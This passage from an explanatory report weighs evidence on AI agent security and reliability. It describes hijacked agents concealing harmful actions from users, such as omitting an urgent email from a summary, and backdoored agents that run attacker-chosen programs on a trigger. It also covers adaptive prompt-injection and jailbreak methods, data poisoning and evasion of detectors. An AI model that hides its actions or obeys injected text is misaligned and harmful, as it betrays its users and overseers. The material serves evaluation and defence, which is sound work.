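| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 61% | 0% | 56% |
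| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 42% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 54% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 66% | 0% | 71% |

The paper's most striking comparison is that attacks on Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had success rates as low as 1% when fixed and above 95% when adaptive. These figures are accurate, but they make the adaptive attack look stronger than the fuller results do. The 1% comes from Spotlighting on MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections, on which only 5% of fixed attacks succeeded even without an added defence. On Gemini, the fixed attack already succeeded 28% and 21% of the time against the two defences. On GPT-5 Mini, the adaptive attack reached only 47% and 69%.

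GPT-5 Mini better illustrates how a fixed test misleads. The fixed attack never worked on it, even with no defence, but the search succeeded in 75% of cases. A buyer who saw only the fixed-attack result would wrongly conclude that the model was safe without added defences.

PIGuard stopped the most attacks on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it switched on. On GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting allowed about as many attacks as PIGuard and didn't reduce the number of tasks completed. The choice of model therefore mattered at least as much as the choice of defence. The researchers expect that a larger search would break GPT-5 Mini as well, though they didn't run one.

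The human competitors defeated every challenge. On 29 combinations of task, model and defence that both people and the search attempted, people collectively succeeded on all 29, the search on 69%, and the best individual who tried them all on 75%. Yet most individual submissions failed. On one task protected by MELON, at most 2.4% worked on any model. Attackers' success rate against the same defence can therefore be about 2% when measured per attempt and 100% when measured by whether a determined group of people eventually succeeds.

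These attackers had more help than a stranger emailing the hospital would get. Their search had access to the filters' confidence scores and the agent's output, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. The researchers did not test defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because most of their test attacks could not have worked against such designs.

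Detectors that monitor a model's internal activity have a similar record. In *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tailored attacks to four such detectors, which then caught between 0% and 28% of jailbreaks. The team's own detector caught 76% on one small, older model and 85% on another.

### Firewalls and deceptive web pages

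In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) tested a defence that they compare to a network firewall. Its main part, the Sanitizer, is a language model that rewrites the output of the agent's tools to remove suspicious instructions before the agent reads it. A second part, the Minimizer, removes unnecessary private details from what the agent sends to its tools.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, fixed attacks succeeded 58% of the time without a defence and never with the Sanitizer. The Sanitizer also reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83% to 74%. Adding the Minimizer reduced that share to 58%, because the Minimizer sometimes deleted details needed for the task.

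The team then attacked the Sanitizer in three stages, using the part of AgentDojo that simulates a workplace chat service. They moved to a stronger attack only when the weaker one failed. Existing attacks never succeeded. Attacks disguised as trustworthy background information succeeded in 12.5% of cases. A language model that knew about the defence and had ten rounds to revise its attacks succeeded in another 17.5%, bringing the total to 30%. The same sequence succeeded against a rival defence, PromptArmor, in 75.5% of cases.

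The Sanitizer's figure of 30 per cent is one of the better results under adaptive attack, and the loss of usefulness was moderate. But the people who built the defence also designed the attack, which ran for only ten rounds. In Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the median number of queries before the search first succeeded ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and defence, so a longer search might well raise the Sanitizer's figure.

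Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found that fixed tests can make agents look worse than they are. Agent Security Bench forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counted their use as a successful attack. When the team let the agent choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 74% to 9%. In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text replaced the bill the agent was supposed to pay, so the agent would have failed even if it had ignored the attacker.

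Agents that operate a web browser also face attacks disguised as ordinary page content. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built 360 test pages imitating ten real websites. Each page has a pop-up that resembles a routine notice, but its button leads to a harmful download, a false login page or a request for permissions. They tested agents that saw only screenshots and agents that also received a list of the page's buttons and links.

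When the attacker had ten rounds to adapt the pages to each defence, it succeeded 92% of the time on average against both types of agent. Adaptation added little in most cases, because the unmodified pages already fooled the undefended agents about 90% of the time and most of the defences made almost no difference. SnapGuard, which reads screenshots, was one exception. It held the fixed attack to 16% on one type of agent and 24% on the other, but the adaptive attack raised these rates to 81% and 78%. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms had come from a measure of image complexity, so it was detecting the pages without recognising the deception.

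DeAction, which checks each proposed action against the user's task, was the most effective defence for the agents with page lists. The adaptive attack still beat it 74% of the time, and DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages. The most effective defence for the screenshot agents was a set of worked examples showing the agent how to be cautious, which limited the attacker's success rate to 70%.

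Zhang and colleagues also retrained a detector on their own attack pages. This cut the fixed attack's success rate to zero, but the detector then flagged 77% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 39% for the other. Staff would probably switch off such a detector within a week. The experiments used a small model with 8 billion parameters, so the exact rates may not apply to the strongest agents. However, pages that fooled this model also fooled two others 84% to 95% of the time.

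### Poisoned training data

Unlike the attacks described so far, which target a finished model, data poisoning targets the text a model learns from, much of which developers collect from the public web. Researchers used to express the amount of text an attacker must plant as a percentage of the training data, typically 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that means planting 260 million, and more for larger models.

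Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, showed that the number of poisoned documents matters more than their percentage of the training data. The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models from scratch at four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained each configuration three times. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, for a total of 72 models.

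The poisoned documents were meant to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. The researchers measured how much the trigger raised the output's perplexity, a score for how unpredictable a text is, and treated a rise of more than 50 as a visible breakdown. One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size, even though the largest models had seen over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

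This is strong evidence that adding clean data doesn't dilute this kind of poison. It is weaker evidence of danger, because a model that produces gibberish when triggered is a nuisance but doesn't help an attacker steal anything. Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful behaviour in fine-tuning, the shorter training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The poisoned examples taught models to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. But an attacker would need access to data that developers usually choose and control themselves.

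The researchers did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives later safety training. In a related experiment, the trigger made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

An attacker also has to get the poison into the training data. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that text left in website comment sections would end up there. They inserted the text into saved copies of pages rather than live ones. Of the sampled pages, 3.4% had comments. About 72% of the inserted text survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of that passed the filters used for a well-known open dataset. Multiplying these gives an overall success rate of 0.13%, so an attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages would have to try roughly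 190,000 pages.

Automated spam could achieve that, but the calculation combines two experiments that used texts of very different lengths. The inserted comments averaged 37.5 words, while the documents in the 250-document study averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 comments might have much less effect. Graf and colleagues also tried having a language model paraphrase web text before training. This removed the gibberish poison, but about two thirds of the planted false claims kept their meaning. Gibberish attacks, which are the easiest to measure in a laboratory, may therefore be among the easier ones to filter out.

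### Harmful actions and larger models

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a much more dangerous behaviour, in which the backdoor was meant to make an AI agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, with poison in the first stage only, and then turned them into agents that type commands on a computer.

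The backdoor survived, and when the trigger was ordinary-looking text that could appear in a user's own request, the 4-billion-parameter agent ran the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test prompts. The figure was 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to plant. Without a trigger, the agents almost never misbehaved and their scores on standard tests matched those of clean models, so a hospital that tested such an agent before buying it would have had no reason to suspect it.

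These results needed far more than 250 poisoned documents. The researchers used around 500,000, which made up 0.1% of the training text. When they cut that to 2,500, the planted trigger worked on only 1.4% of prompts, though this was a single training run. The near-constant number of documents found for gibberish shouldn't be assumed to apply to complicated actions.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger models were easier to compromise in Hu and colleagues' experiments, where the rate for the ordinary-looking trigger rose from 13% to 52% to 93% across the three sizes. Graf and colleagues found the reverse for a milder effect, a preference for one company over its rival. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest models kept about 40% of the bias, and their larger ones under 15%. The two studies differ in behaviour, training and model size, any of which could explain the disagreement.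 Both used models far smaller than commercial ones, and smaller than the 13 billion parameters of the 2025 study. Hu and colleagues expect the danger to be at least as great at commercial scale, but say they lacked the computing power to confirm it.

### Removing a backdoor

The surest way to remove a backdoor from a model is to retrain the model without the poisoned data, but this is extremely expensive for a large model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make a model unlearn the backdoor. One common method trains the model to do worse on the poisoned examples.

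Unlearning can make the original attack fail without removing the backdoor. According to *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), the trigger often stays active and produces a different wrong answer. For example, if a hospital's mail sorter had learned to discard any message containing a certain phrase, unlearning might lead it to mark those messages as routine instead. The sorter would then pass a test that checked only for discarded mail. The paper proposes training the model to give the same answer whether or not the trigger is present, and reports that this shift to a different wrong answer happens less than with earlier methods.

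That approach requires knowing the trigger, which developers usually don't. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) investigates whether removing known backdoors can also weaken unknown ones. It describes related work on models with a trigger that makes them switch language. That work found that the trigger mostly used the same internal components the models normally use to select a language. If that is typical, developers can't simply remove the components a backdoor uses, because the model also needs them for ordinary work.

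### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

The board game Go is a useful test of whether such flaws disappear as AI systems become more capable, because programs have played it far better than any person since the late 2010s.

FAR.AI researchers trained a program that beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program and one of the strongest, in 97% of games. It learned by playing repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo, with a reward for winning. Amateurs could easily beat the resulting player, but it beat KataGo by luring it into building a ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly judged to be safe until it was too late to prevent their capture. The strategy also worked against other leading programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, learned it and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

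KataGo's developers responded by adding positions from the attack to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this repair and two others. One alternated between training new attackers and training the program to resist them. The other replaced the program's neural network with one of a different type, in case the original design was to blame. The repairs stopped some known attacks, but newly trained opponents won 91% of games against the developers' version, 81% against the version from repeated training and 78% against the new network. Most of the reliable new attacks were variations on the ring.

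Go should have been an easy case because it has fixed rules, a clear winner and as many practice games as a developer can run, whereas a language model has to deal with anything a stranger might type. The result doesn't prove that nobody can repair such flaws, and the attackers had unlimited practice against an opponent that couldn't change. But KataGo's record against normal opponents didn't reveal the problem, because large rings of stones hardly ever occur in normal play.

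## Public competitions and independent tests

Laboratory researchers mostly attack one defence at a time, under conditions they choose. Public competitions and independent tests expose many companies' models to attack under the same conditions, so a buyer such as the hospital can compare them. Competitions also show what happens when hundreds of people try to break a model.

### Hijacking an agent without the user noticing

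Gray Swan, a security company that AI developers hire to test their models, offered $40,000 in prizes to people who could hijack AI agents with indirect prompt injections. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, of which 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

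The agent used tools for jobs such as shopping, healthcare and finance in 18 scenarios, worked on software in 15, and operated a computer by looking at screenshots in eight. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls a single marketing message in the inbox and has to use it to make the assistant mark an email about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. At a hospital, the missing email could report an abnormal test result.

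An attack usually counted as successful only if it also stayed hidden from the user. In 32 scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model checked the agent's final reply for any sign of it. The other nine scenarios used only one of these checks. Dziemian and colleagues required secrecy because people tend to read the reply rather than the long log of the agent's actions. If an assistant mentions that it has just forwarded some records, a hospital can react.

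The published rates are lower than the rates of hijacking because they count only attacks that also met the concealment standard. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and met the standard in about half of those. Claude Opus 4.5 took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts and met the standard in about a quarter of those. If any leaked record would harm a hospital, whether or not the leak was concealed, the hospital should plan around the higher hijacking rates.

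The success rate also depends on whether it is calculated from attempts or submissions. Participants could try an attack, watch the agent's response and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. Successes made up 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. Attacks succeeded more often on agents that used tools (4.8%) than on those that operated a computer (3.1%) or wrote software (2.5%). Gemini 2.5 Pro was much more vulnerable than its average when operating a computer, with 16.2% of attacks succeeding.

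The organisers made attacks much easier in several ways. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take, whereas a stranger writing to the hospital would know neither. The organisers also asked developers to switch off the filters that normally surround some of the models, and they disabled step-by-step reasoning in most models. However, attacks were harder in that participants had only one chance to influence the agent and couldn't follow up on its reply.

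Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are to single-chance attacks of this kind. That is fair with respect to the attacker's information, but not the attacker's skill, because the rates average over all participants and a small number of skilled people produced a disproportionate share of the successes. An expert with the same information could succeed much more often than 0.5% of the time.

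More capable models were only slightly harder to hijack. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and found a correlation of −0.31. With so few models, this could easily arise by chance (p = 0.3). The December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found a similarly weak relationship in data from an earlier Gray Swan competition. In both cases, capability accounted for about a tenth of the variation between models.

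The developer seems to matter more. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the science questions, but attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Within Anthropic's Claude family, attacks succeeded less often against larger models, at rates of 0.5%, 1.0% and 1.3% from largest to smallest. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design, and its model came first, but participants saw the models under random false names, so they couldn't have gone easier on a favourite.

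Attacks that worked on strong models also tended to work on weak ones. The organisers reran 2,679 successful attacks on every model. The 44 that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on the others. None of those that had worked on Alibaba's Qwen3 worked on Opus. One group of 63 nearly identical attacks covered 21 of the 41 scenarios and nine models. An attacker who doesn't know which model the hospital uses can therefore practise on the most resistant one available and have a reasonable chance against the rest.

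### How many attempts an attacker needs

A success rate of 0.5% sounds reassuring until someone tries repeatedly. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts reaches one half when n = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p). That takes about 139 attempts against the best model in the competition (p = 0.5%) and about 8 against the worst (p = 8.5%). The 17-fold difference is a real improvement, but a program can easily send 139 emails.

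Attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 across the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results (the other four came from a trial round), or about 324 per scenario. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of succeeding, there would have been about seven scenarios in which no attack succeeded. There were 24. Participants spread their attempts unevenly, which explains some of the gap but probably not all of it.

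Developers' own figures show the same pattern. In a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, very strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat reported results from Anthropic's February 2026 system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's testing. When Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface without added safeguards, the first attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. The last column of the table applies the formula to each first-attempt rate.

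| Model | Attempts | Measured success | If attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 1 | 17.8% | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |

An invented example comes close to the Opus 4.5 figures. Suppose half of all tasks are impossible to attack, and each attempt on the other half has a 10% chance of success. The average success rate is 5% after one attempt, 33% after ten, and 50% after 100. It can't rise above 50% because more attempts don't help with the impossible half. The formula overestimates the success rate of repeated attempts whenever tasks differ in difficulty and the attacker learns nothing between attempts.

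But attackers do learn, which has the opposite effect. They can see what nearly worked and adjust it, as the adaptive attackers did in the laboratory. They can also reuse attacks that worked. When the competition's organisers reran successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker might need hundreds of attempts to find a message that hijacks one hospital's assistant, and then only one or two to hijack the same assistant at another hospital. Needing many attempts is less of an obstacle if the attacker can make them in private, on a copy of the product, where neither hospital will see the failures.

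The attack success rate depends as much on what the agent is allowed to do as on the attacker's persistence. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, even without added safeguards. When the model operated a computer, the success rate over 200 attempts was 78.6% without added safeguards and 57.1% with them. A vendor could therefore truthfully give a buyer an attack success rate anywhere from 0% to 78.6% for the same model.

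A long run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of security than it appears. In June 2026, the programmer Willison (2026) discussed a public challenge in which 6,000 injection attempts had failed. If those attempts were independent and equally likely to succeed, the success rate would very probably be below 1 in 2,000, since a higher rate would give less than a 5% chance of 6,000 failures. But this estimate applies only to attackers like those who took part. Willison accepted that developers' training seems to have made injections much harder, but still advised against using AI where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

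### What it costs to find a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, the nonprofit whose researchers beat the Go programs, measures the strength of safeguards in dollars. It looks for universal jailbreaks, each of which works on most harmful requests in a subject, so an attacker needs to find only one. FAR.AI published its first results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026).

For the technical report *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) collected 67 building blocks of known jailbreaks, mostly from published papers and online forums. These building blocks, such as fictional framings and ways of disguising text, can form more than 100 million combinations. The team tested 1,000 combinations chosen largely at random and another 500 that one experienced tester had put together.

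The requests covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats, with 72 in each of the five areas. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the requests in at least one area. To save money, the team first tested every combination on a few requests, then ran the full set only on the combinations that did well.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
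|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The expert tried half as many combinations, so comparing counts understates the expert's advantage. About 6% of the random combinations were universal against Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. For Gemini, the shares were about 2% and 46%. The expert didn't tailor the combinations to any model or subject, so a specialist could presumably do better.

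The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower limit on the cost of finding a jailbreak for Claude or GPT by random search, calculated from a search that found none. If 1,000 random combinations all fail, the true success rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, so a random search would have to test at least several hundred combinations, on average, to find one that works. The real cost could be far higher, and there may be no jailbreak for this method to find. The limit doesn't apply to other methods of attack, which could be cheaper.

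FAR.AI overstated one result in its announcement, which said that $58 was enough for an attack on Grok 4.5 that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". Under the technical report's definition, the attack had to work in only one of the five domains. None of the expert's 500 combinations was a universal biological jailbreak for Grok 4.5, although ten had been for the previous version. Cyber was the cheapest domain to attack, at $24.

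Automated judges scored the answers, and Timm and colleagues checked 600 of these scores against human judgements. The judges wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes but missed 23.6% of real successes, so the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher. The people who checked the scores weren't weapons experts, though. They checked whether answers were specific enough for an expert to assess, but didn't establish that the instructions would work. The leaderboard therefore measures whether a model cooperates, which is only part of whether it would help someone cause a disaster.

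The tests also exclude adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues say can be especially effective against the best-defended models. They left these attacks out because running them on thousands of combinations would take too many resources. The laboratory comparison of fixed and adaptive attacks suggests that this is a serious omission. FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health" and says it held some attacks back.

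### Whether weak safeguards are a choice

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets the standard if no known or easily discovered jailbreak of the listed kinds reliably gets it to help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, but if a model fails, its developer hasn't adopted protections that competitors already use and have described publicly. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the AI systems they buy to meet the standard.

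FAR.AI concludes from this that "security today is a choice, not a limit of technology". The argument is strong for the attacks it tested. Two companies sell highly capable models that resisted all 1,500 combinations, as did their previous versions, so resisting them is clearly possible. Grok's record also supports the conclusion. Its developer eliminated the biological jailbreaks between one version and the next, while the other four areas stayed about as weak or got worse, which looks more like a result of priorities than of a scientific barrier.

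The conclusion doesn't extend to attacks outside the test. It also leaves out the drawbacks of stronger safeguards, because the ranking doesn't count the legitimate questions that a model refuses. A hospital's toxicologist, for example, may have good reason to ask about nerve agents. UK AISI points out that safeguards are easier to build for subjects with few harmless uses, because blocking them inconveniences fewer people. Cybersecurity has many harmless uses, so a company could reasonably accept more risk there than in biological weapons. Neither point justifies a model that anyone can jailbreak for $24, but the word "choice" makes the decision sound simpler than it is.

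### Why British government testers broke every system

UK AISI has tested safeguards more aggressively. By December 2025, its experts had found a universal jailbreak for each system whose safeguards they had examined. To count, a jailbreak had to produce answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

However, the best systems had come to take much longer to break. UK AISI compared two leading models released six months apart and tried to make each help with biological misuse. An expert broke the earlier model in ten minutes with a technique that was already public. Breaking the later one took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new technique. Biological misuse is one of the subjects that developers defend most heavily, and progress was much slower in other subjects and at some companies. UK AISI also expected a novice to need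 far longer than its experts did.

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for two of the four models it tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, while UK AISI found one for every model it tested. These results are compatible because both the methods and the models differed. FAR.AI ran a fixed set of attacks built mostly from public material, while UK AISI's experts could spend hours studying one system and invent new attacks. UK AISI's later model might well have passed if it had faced only FAR.AI's attacks. UK AISI's report also covers systems released up to October 2025, and FAR.AI ran its tests in July 2026, so Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol may simply be harder to jailbreak than any model in the earlier report.

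The costs can't be compared directly either. At an assumed $200 an hour, seven hours of an expert's time would cost $1,400, a tenth of FAR.AI's lower limit for its two strongest models. UK AISI's experts were working on an older model, so this doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 is easier to break than FAR.AI thinks. But a dollar figure has little meaning without the method of attack. Many people who could spend $58 also couldn't hire a skilled jailbreaker or become one.

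UK AISI and FAR.AI both found that some recent systems fell to basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took specialists hours to break. Both attributed the difference mainly to how much effort each company had put into its defences. If anyone can download a model's parameters, users can cheaply remove its refusal training and switch off any filters, and the developer can't patch copies that are already on other people's computers.

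*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, says there is still no accepted way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or to compare them between models. Developers and outsiders can also disagree about whether a jailbreak has happened. SecurityWeek reported that after a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Claude Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from the model and the rest contained only general information already available elsewhere. Anthropic has an interest in saying this, but it may be right, since a model can discuss a dangerous subject without giving anyone useful help.

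### Results for newer models

Models have become harder to hijack since the competition. Its organisers ran their collection of successful attacks on Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition. The attacks worked 16% of the time, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The improvement may be smaller against attacks designed for Gemini 3 Pro, since participants had designed these for other models. In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside prompt injection test by Gray Swan.

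In an earlier competition, Gray Swan recorded attack success rates from 1.47% to 6.49%, depending on the model. In the later range of 0.5% to 8.5%, the lowest rate is lower and the highest is higher. These results can't be used to measure how much agents improved in between, because the scenarios were different and the earlier competition didn't require attacks to stay hidden.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives more recent figures for models that anyone can download. Reflection, which makes Beam, planted one fixed message in simulated emails and other material to see whether agents would obey it. In the test based on AgentDojo, five of the 11 models obeyed less than 1% of the time. Beam obeyed 3.1% of the time, and Inkling 1T, the weakest model, obeyed 43.4% of the time. A short instruction to treat whatever tools return as data reduced Inkling's rate to 1.1% and Beam's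 to 0.3%, and hardly affected the ordinary tasks the agents completed.

Reflection says the test doesn't measure resistance to attackers who adapt their messages. It also hired Gray Swan to attack Beam with an automated system that makes up to 200 attempts per scenario. Individual injection attempts seldom worked, but the system found a successful one in most of the injection scenarios. For requests about biological and chemical weapons, it succeeded in fewer than half. Gray Swan had trained the injection attacker on Claude models, so one trained on Beam might have succeeded more often.

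Reflection lists further rounds of the public competition in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. Gray Swan runs them with UK AISI and its US counterpart. In 2025 the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) (NIST, 2025). It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to its page on NIST's website. The latest change probably follows from President Trump's September 2026 order telling federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The centre still tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

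Products change faster than the rankings. Anthropic replaced Claude Fable 5 with version 5.1 in September 2026 and version 5.2 in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are also newer than the models FAR.AI tested in July. Gemini 3.1 Pro's poor result is therefore a reason to test Gemini 4 carefully, but it isn't evidence that Gemini 4 is weak.

A test result also applies to the particular configuration tested. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos. Dziemian and colleagues tested models with their filters off, whereas the hospital would be buying a complete product. Gray Swan's latest public contest is closer to the hospital's situation because it offers rewards for hijacking agents inside the software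 that companies use to run them.

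## Reliability measured without an attacker

Public competitions test models against people trying to make them misbehave. But most of the hospital's mail comes from people who only want an appointment, and the assistant can mishandle their messages too. Researchers measure how often agents make such mistakes by running them repeatedly on the same ordinary tasks and comparing the results.

### What an average hides

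Vendors usually report an AI system's accuracy, the share of test tasks it completes correctly. Suppose the hospital's assistant needs 20 steps to deal with a referral, such as reading the letter, finding the patient's record and checking which clinics have space. A single error spoils the result. If the assistant gets each step right 95% of the time and errors are independent, it handles about 36% of referrals correctly (0.95²⁰). To get 95% of referrals right, it would need to get 99.7% of the steps right.

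Real steps aren't independent. An agent may notice a mistake and correct it, and several errors may have the same cause. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn against multiplying the reliabilities of agents that run on the same model, because such agents tend to fail together. Shared failures make a chain of steps more reliable than the formula predicts, since the errors fall on fewer referrals. But they also make a second opinion less useful. If the assistant and a separate checker each miss 5% of urgent letters, only 0.25% get past both when their errors are independent, but the full 5% do when they always miss the same letters.

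An average also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. Imagine two hospital booking assistants that are both 80% accurate. One handles every new booking correctly and gets every cancellation wrong, so the hospital can give cancellations to a clerk. The other has an 80% chance of getting any request right on each attempt, and nobody can tell in advance which attempts will fail. If each tried every task five times, the first would succeed all five times on 80% of tasks, and the second on about 33% (0.8⁵).

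Toloka's *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem* reports that the best of 18 models, GPT-5.5, succeeded in all five attempts on only 52% of routine business tasks. Toloka sells data for training and testing AI, so it benefits from showing that models need more of both. The other 48% combines tasks the model can never do with tasks it can do only sometimes.

### Twelve measures of reliability

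In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University set out to measure reliability separately from accuracy. They studied how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors, cars and other dangerous machines, and found four recurring concerns. They turned these into 12 metrics, each scored from 0 to 1. The table gives a main formula for each concern.

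| Dimension | Meaning | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Doing the same thing each time | Average over tasks of (2p̂ − 1)² |
| Robustness | Still succeeding when conditions change | Accuracy after the change ÷ normal accuracy, up to 1 |
| Predictability | Reporting confidence that matches the results | 1 − average of (c − y)² |
| Safety | Breaking few rules, and none badly | 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity) |

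In the consistency formula, p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent completed a task. A task scores 1 if the agent completes it every time or never, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. A task completed in four runs out of five scores (2 × 0.8 − 1)² = 0.36. The predictable assistant would score 1 despite mishandling every cancellation, so the consistency score means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

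In the predictability formula, c is the agent's reported confidence, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The score depends on calibration and discrimination, which the researchers also measure separately. A well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. To measure calibration, the researchers group tasks by reported confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtract the weighted average gap from 1. Discrimination is the chance that an agent reports more confidence on a randomly chosen success than on a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An assistant that reported 80% confidence for every email and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but its reported confidence wouldn't help the hospital decide which emails to pass to a clerk.

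The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### How the tests worked

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first, GAIA, tests general AI assistants. The team used 165 of its questions, which call for skills such as browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The second, τ-bench, simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26.

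They ran every task five times, with the models' deliberate randomness switched off where possible. They also reworded the instructions, adding typos and abbreviations, and changed details such as date formats and the names of data fields. In another test, each tool call had a 20% chance of triggering a fault, such as a timeout or a server error.

The fault test was milder than its 20% fault probability suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test program retries a faulty call up to three times, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, before passing the fault on to the agent. If the program ran as written, faults reached the agent on only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3).

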